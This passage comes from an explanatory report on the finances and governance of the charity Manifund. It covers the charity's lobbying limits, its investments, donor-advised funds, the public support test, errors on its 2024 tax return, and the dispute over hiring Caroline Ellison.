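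Manifold for Charity has written that almost all its recipients promise not to lobby, and that it waives this promise in "rare special cases" while staying within the expenditure test. The 2026 agreements described above forbid campaigning for candidates but contain no separate promise about legislation. Manifund may have changed its standard terms, in which case it now has to track more recipients' lobbying.

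Elmore's proposal raised $5,310 from Chen and Joel Becker. She went on to lead PauseAI US, which became a charity and received $100,000 from Manifund in 2024. That status made the group easier to pay, but Manifund could still fund only a limited amount of its lobbying.

The same return lists $100,000 for the Center for Land Economics to promote Georgism, the idea that governments should tax the value of land. The center is a 501(c)(4), a type of nonprofit that can lobby freely. Manifund can support the center's research and public education under the 1968 ruling, but any money it gave for lobbying would count toward Manifund's own lobbying limit.

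On the return, Manifund also answered yes to a question about lobbying. The question covers charities that have chosen the expenditure test even if they did no lobbying that year, so the answer doesn't show that Manifund paid for any lobbying.

### Investments and loans

Manifund also puts money into companies. A charity can do this if the deal serves its purposes and doesn't improperly enrich a private owner. Manifund thinks that investments and loans suit companies better than grants do, especially above $100,000, because they encourage financial discipline.

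Its main examples are three deals by Jueyan Zhang: a $400,000 investment in Equistamp, which evaluates AI systems; a $350,000 investment in Seldon, which supports AI safety startups; and a $400,000 loan to Ink & Switch, a software research lab. The charity's balance sheet showed only $40,000 in investments and no loans at the end of 2024, so the three deals probably came later.

Manifund's general policy is to return any proceeds to the regrantor's Manifund account. If the Equistamp stake doubled in value and Manifund sold it, $800,000 would go back into Zhang's account for other projects, but Zhang couldn't keep the profit. If Equistamp failed, the account would lose the $400,000.

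This makes an investment more attractive than a grant if the company does well, since the same donation can pay for several projects in turn. But an investment is harder for Manifund to oversee than a grant to a researcher, which only requires checking that the work is charitable and that she did it. Manifund also has to judge whether the investment's price is fair, since overpaying would give charitable money to the company's other shareholders.

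### Donor-advised funds and payments to individuals

Manifold for Charity reported both donor-advised funds or similar accounts and grants to individuals on its 2024 return. If a $10,000 grant to an individual came from a donor-advised fund, the charity would owe $2,000 in tax, and a manager who knowingly approved the grant could owe up to $500.

But the charity could have given both answers without owing any tax. The form also covers "similar" accounts that may not legally be donor-advised funds, and a charity can use donor-advised funds for grants to organizations while paying individuals from other money. Siviq's copy doesn't show how many accounts there were, how much they held or which money paid for which grants.

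An account is legally a donor-advised fund if it is identified with a particular donor's gifts, a charity owns it, and the donor, or someone the donor appoints, expects to advise on its use because of the gift. Manifund's programs fit this definition to different degrees.

A regrantor whose budget comes from Manifund's general pool is probably outside the definition, because Manifund chose the regrantor and no particular donor has a say. A donor who chooses which projects to fund from a personal balance seems much closer to meeting the definition. D's arrangement in 2023 is harder to classify, because D picked the regrantors and the definition includes advisers whom a donor appoints. Self-funded regrantors may be the closest of all, since they advise on their own donations. Manifund encourages them to support independent researchers.

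The exceptions include one for some travel and study grants awarded by a committee that the charity chooses. Manifund may rely on an exception, or it may keep the two kinds of money apart in its internal records, but it does not appear to have explained publicly which it does. A self-funded regrantor who mainly wants to support individuals should ask Manifund how it classifies the account before donating, because any tax would come out of the charity's money.

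## How dependent is Manifund on large donors, and how well is the money controlled?

US tax law treats a 501(c)(3) organization as a private foundation unless it shows that it belongs in another category. Manifold for Charity avoids that classification by claiming broad public support, which the IRS checks with a calculation called the public support test. Based on its 2024 return, the charity would narrowly miss the test's usual threshold.

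The result matters more to Manifund than to most charities. If it were a private foundation, it would usually need the same IRS approval as the family foundation that wants to fund a physicist, and donor-advised funds would find it much harder to give to Manifund.

### The public support test

The test divides a charity's public support over five years by its total support. A charity passes if the result is at least one third.

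Large gifts count in full toward total support, but each donor's gifts count as public support only up to 2% of that total. Manifold for Charity's total was $5,723,731, so the cap was about $114,475. Someone who gave $1,000 added $1,000 to both numbers. Someone who gave $400,000 added $400,000 to the total but only $114,475 to public support. (Gifts from governments and from most other publicly supported charities escape the cap.)

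These are the charity's figures, from Siviq's copy of the return:

| | 2023 | 2024 | Both years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gifts | $1,661,210 | $3,939,102 | $5,600,312 |
| Investment income | $9,000 | $114,419 | $123,419 |
| Total support | $1,670,210 | $4,053,521 | $5,723,731 |
| Gifts above the cap | | | $3,939,441 |
| Public support (gifts minus the amount above the cap) | | | $1,660,871 |

$1,660,871 is 29.0% of $5,723,731. The charity would have reached a third with about $370,000 more in small gifts, which is nearly four times what forty small donors gave to posted projects in 2023.

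Missing the threshold has no effect yet. A new charity keeps its public charity status for its first five years regardless of the result, and Manifold for Charity ticked the box for this exemption. Its fifth year is 2026, so the test first applies in 2027. The charity can then pass using its figures for either 2023–2027 or 2022–2026.

A charity with public support below one third can still qualify with at least 10% if it can show that it actively seeks money from the public. The IRS also considers factors such as whether the board represents the community. Manifund has a good case on fundraising, since anyone can donate to a posted project, but a weaker one on its board, which had three members in 2024.

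Self-funded regrantors could improve the score. Twenty AI lab employees who gave $100,000 each would add $2 million in public support, because each would be under the cap, while one donor who gave the same $2 million would add about $154,000.

### The gift left out of the test

The charity left a $1,241,000 gift from an unnamed donor, dated June 15, 2023, out of the calculation by listing it as an "unusual grant." The IRS allows this for a large, unexpected gift from an outsider drawn to the charity's public work, if counting the gift would hurt the charity's score.

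Leaving out the gift raises the public support percentage because the gift would add $1,241,000 to total support but only about $139,000 to public support. With the gift included, the percentage would be about 26%, or slightly higher because a larger total also raises the cap on how much counts from other large donors.

This one gift made up 42% of the charity's contributions in 2023, which is the return's clearest evidence of dependence on a single donor.

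This gift may be part of the $1.5 million that Manifund announced from D. The date fits, since D came to Manifund in May 2023 and regranting launched in July. But the amount is $259,000 lower, and the charity described the gift as "General support of Manifold Markets," with no mention of regranting. D might have paid in installments, or this gift might have come from someone else. The public copy of the return doesn't identify the donor because the IRS withholds donors' names.

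The description is also odd because it names Manifold Markets, which is the company, not the charity. Whoever filled in the form probably used the wrong name.

### Doubts about the 29%

The charity subtracted $3,939,441 for large gifts, only $339 more than the total of all gifts it received in 2024. The subtracted amount should be the part of large donors' gifts above the cap over two years, so there is little reason for it to nearly match the total from all donors in one year. It looks as if someone put the 2024 total on the wrong line, with a small error.

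If so, the charity in effect counted nearly all of its 2023 gifts as public and almost none of its 2024 gifts. Neither is likely to be right. The 2023 gifts probably included SFF's $400,000, most of which would be above the cap unless it came through a public charity. Some of the ACX Grants money came from donor-advised funds, and the IRS has traditionally counted such gifts in full because they legally come from the charity that runs the fund. The true public share could be above or below one third.

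The charity also entered zero for 2022, although it received $500,000 from the FTX Future Fund that year. Adding that grant would leave the result at about 29%, since most of it would be above the cap. The unusual grant accounts for all but $20,940 of the gap between the 2023 gifts used in the test and the $2,923,150 reported elsewhere on the return.

The charity will need to correct these figures before 2027, because the first binding calculation will use some of the same years.

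### Board, audit and bookkeeping

The 2024 return lists three directors: Austin Chen, who worked full time, and Vishal Maini and Ross Rheingans-Yoo, who each gave about an hour a week. The charity counted two of the three as independent, which roughly means it doesn't pay them or do business with them. Three directors is normal for a small charity, and two independent ones can outvote the chief executive, but an hour a week isn't much time to oversee $3 million in grants.

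The charity reported having no written conflict-of-interest policy. Such a policy tells directors when to disclose a personal interest and stay out of a vote. It can be a few pages long, and the IRS publishes a sample, so a charity's small size is a poor excuse for not having one.

The FTX lawsuit shows why Manifund needs a conflict-of-interest policy. According to Piancey, FTX sued Manifold Markets in 2024 and added Manifund in July 2025. Chen, who posts on the Effective Altruism Forum as Austin, wrote that his Manifold stock might be worth $1–2 million on paper, though he would discount that sharply. If the company and the charity settle together, he has a personal interest in how they divide the cost. Rheingans-Yoo also has a past connection to FTX. LittleSis' *Leadership & Staff*, a page in a database of links between influential people, lists him under the FTX Foundation. Neither fact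 implies wrongdoing, but a policy should cover such connections.

No outside accountant had audited or reviewed Manifold for Charity's 2024 accounts when it filed them. In an audit, an accountant checks the books against evidence such as bank statements. California generally requires one once a charity's revenue, excluding government money, reaches $2 million a year, and Manifold for Charity took in $4.2 million. It may have had an audit after filing, or an exception may apply, but Manifund does not appear to have published an audit or explained why there isn't one.

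The directors received a copy of the return before the charity filed it. But the charity also wrote, "No review was or will be conducted," which may be why so many odd entries survived:

| Entry | Why it looks wrong |
|---|---|
| $97,133 in pay for officers, directors and key employees | All three people listed show $0, and Chen says he has never taken a salary from Manifund |
| $117,941 in total pay | The charity reported no employees and no payroll taxes |
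| All $1.68m of net assets under donor restrictions | This would leave nothing for the charity's own running costs |
| $0 of grants counted as program spending | Grants were $3.12m and are the charity's main program |
| $416,488 in foreign grants | The regions listed add up to only $279,958 |

None of this suggests that money is missing. The pay probably went to a contractor or staff member and was reported on the wrong line. The 24 grants to American organizations add up exactly to the reported total, and the charity reported no significant theft or misuse of its assets. Still, a competent accountant would have caught most of these errors within a few hours.

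The charity also uses cash accounting, which records money only when it comes in or goes out. This is legal and simple, but it suits a grantmaker badly. If Manifund approves a $100,000 grant in December and pays it in January, its year-end accounts make it look $100,000 richer than it is.

Manifund's heavy reliance on Chen is a more basic weakness. The return names him as the person who keeps the books. In a post that Toon quoted, Chen wrote that before Ellison joined, the "people behind Manifund" were "just me." Charities normally have one person approve a payment and another record it. A one-person staff can't do that without help from the board or an outside bookkeeper.

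### What outsiders can check

Manifund partly makes up for this by publishing far more than most grantmakers do. Besides its grants, it publishes its source code, underlying data and a finances page. In the discussion under *Announcing Manifund Regrants*, a commenter suggested that some details, such as medical expenses, should be visible only to donors. Chen suggested withholding only dangerous information, such as how to build a bomb.

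This openness makes it easy to question a grant. It is less useful for finding accounting errors, because outsiders can see Manifund's database but not its bank account. A donor whose page shows $10,000 can't tell whether the charity holds $10,000 for that account. Checking this requires comparing the database with the bank records, as an audit would.

The published numbers also don't provide a clear set of accounts. In September 2026, Chen estimated that Manifund held $6–8 million, "depending on how you count." Most of it was in donors' accounts or belonged to projects such as the Frame Fellowship. The $400,000 or so that Manifund could spend freely would last three to six months, mainly because of the cost of running Mox.

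Manifund can therefore hold millions of dollars and still be short of money. If it collected its 5% charge on all of the roughly $10 million it moved in a year, it would earn $500,000. Losing a donor who gave $2 million a year would cost it $100,000 of that income, an amount equal to a quarter of its free reserves.

The 2025 return could resolve some of these questions. With the usual extension, it was due in mid-November 2026, but public databases often take months to add new returns. A donor who doesn't want to wait can ask Manifund for a copy, which it must provide by law.

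### The hiring of Caroline Ellison

Alameda Research, which Ellison ran, secretly received billions of dollars of FTX customers' money. She pleaded guilty to fraud and conspiracy, as Derschowitz recounts in *Where Is Caroline Ellison Now?* (2026). She received a two-year prison sentence and was released in January 2026.

Chen liked her writing and invited her to Manifest, a festival, where she asked him about a job. She began a work trial on July 13 and became a full-time employee on August 10. She wrote posts and helped users as "Carol" for the two months before Manifund announced her hiring on September 11.

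Ellison said she used a pseudonym because she didn't want a public announcement if she might lose the job a month later. That explains using it during the trial period, but not for the month after she was hired. Chen apologized for a "minor deception" but still thought it was the right decision, because famous people often work under other names. That would be a good defense if she had only been writing blog posts, but she was also working on the system that tracks donors' money, so donors had a stronger interest in knowing who she was.

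Besides citing his debt to the Future Fund, Chen said that he believed in redemption and that Ellison had admitted her faults, helped creditors and served her time. He added that Manifund needed capable people and that she knew finance.

His best evidence was a reconciliation tool she built, which matched one set of records against another and found several misregistered transactions "in the 5-6 figures." If a donor sends $50,000 and the database records it twice, for example, the donor's page will show $100,000, and Manifund could grant $50,000 it doesn't have. Chen didn't say whether the errors were like this, whether the figure was for each transaction or all of them, or whether anyone lost money.

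The tool counts in Ellison's favor, but Manifund's earlier controls look weak, because errors that large had gone uncorrected in a database that Manifund invites the public to inspect.

Many readers were unconvinced. One commenter, Electrace, argued that most of Chen's reasons were personal and that building such a tool should be the minimum for the job, especially now that AI can write much of the code. Electrace also asked whether Manifund had advertised the position or considered anyone else. Another commenter, Cate Hall, called the hire "truly terrible judgment" that would hurt other effective altruist groups as well.

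The most detailed objection came from Zachary Robinson, who runs the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), which hosts conferences for the movement. He had led another charity, Effective Ventures US, through the aftermath of FTX. Robinson supports second chances, but he thought Ellison had moved much too quickly from prison to a position of influence over charitable money. He wrote that a recent conviction for financial fraud would rule someone out of a finance job at CEA, even if nobody outside CEA would mind. CEA would stop giving Manifund a platform, including recruiting booths at its events.

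Chen called CEA's response "entirely reasonable" and hoped to regain its trust. He also pointed out that Manifund was a minor part of the movement, with two full-time staff, and said he hadn't expected people to treat the hire as representing effective altruism as a whole.

Chen replied to donors that they should judge Manifund by its work and could inspect its code, data and finances, including Ellison's changes to the code. He added that he and Ellison would be "extremely motivated" not to repeat FTX's mistakes. This only partly answers Robinson. Donors need to know whether Ellison can move money by herself and who checks her work, and Chen does not appear to have said. A rule requiring a director to approve large payments would reassure donors more than either person's motivation.

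The damage is hard to measure. The day after the announcement, Chen wrote that it "might be lights out for Manifund." Toon called the fallout "catastrophic," though the main concrete loss he reported was CEA's platform. Manifund was still operating in late November, when Jacobin's *Effective Altruism Is Increasingly Just Funding Itself* (2026) mentioned the "considerable uproar" over Ellison's job.

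No large donor appears to have said publicly whether they will stay or leave, and the other directors don't appear to have commented. Robinson described the hire as "a unilateral call by Austin and Caroline." Only the board can overrule Chen at Manifund, and it isn't clear whether it voted on the hire.
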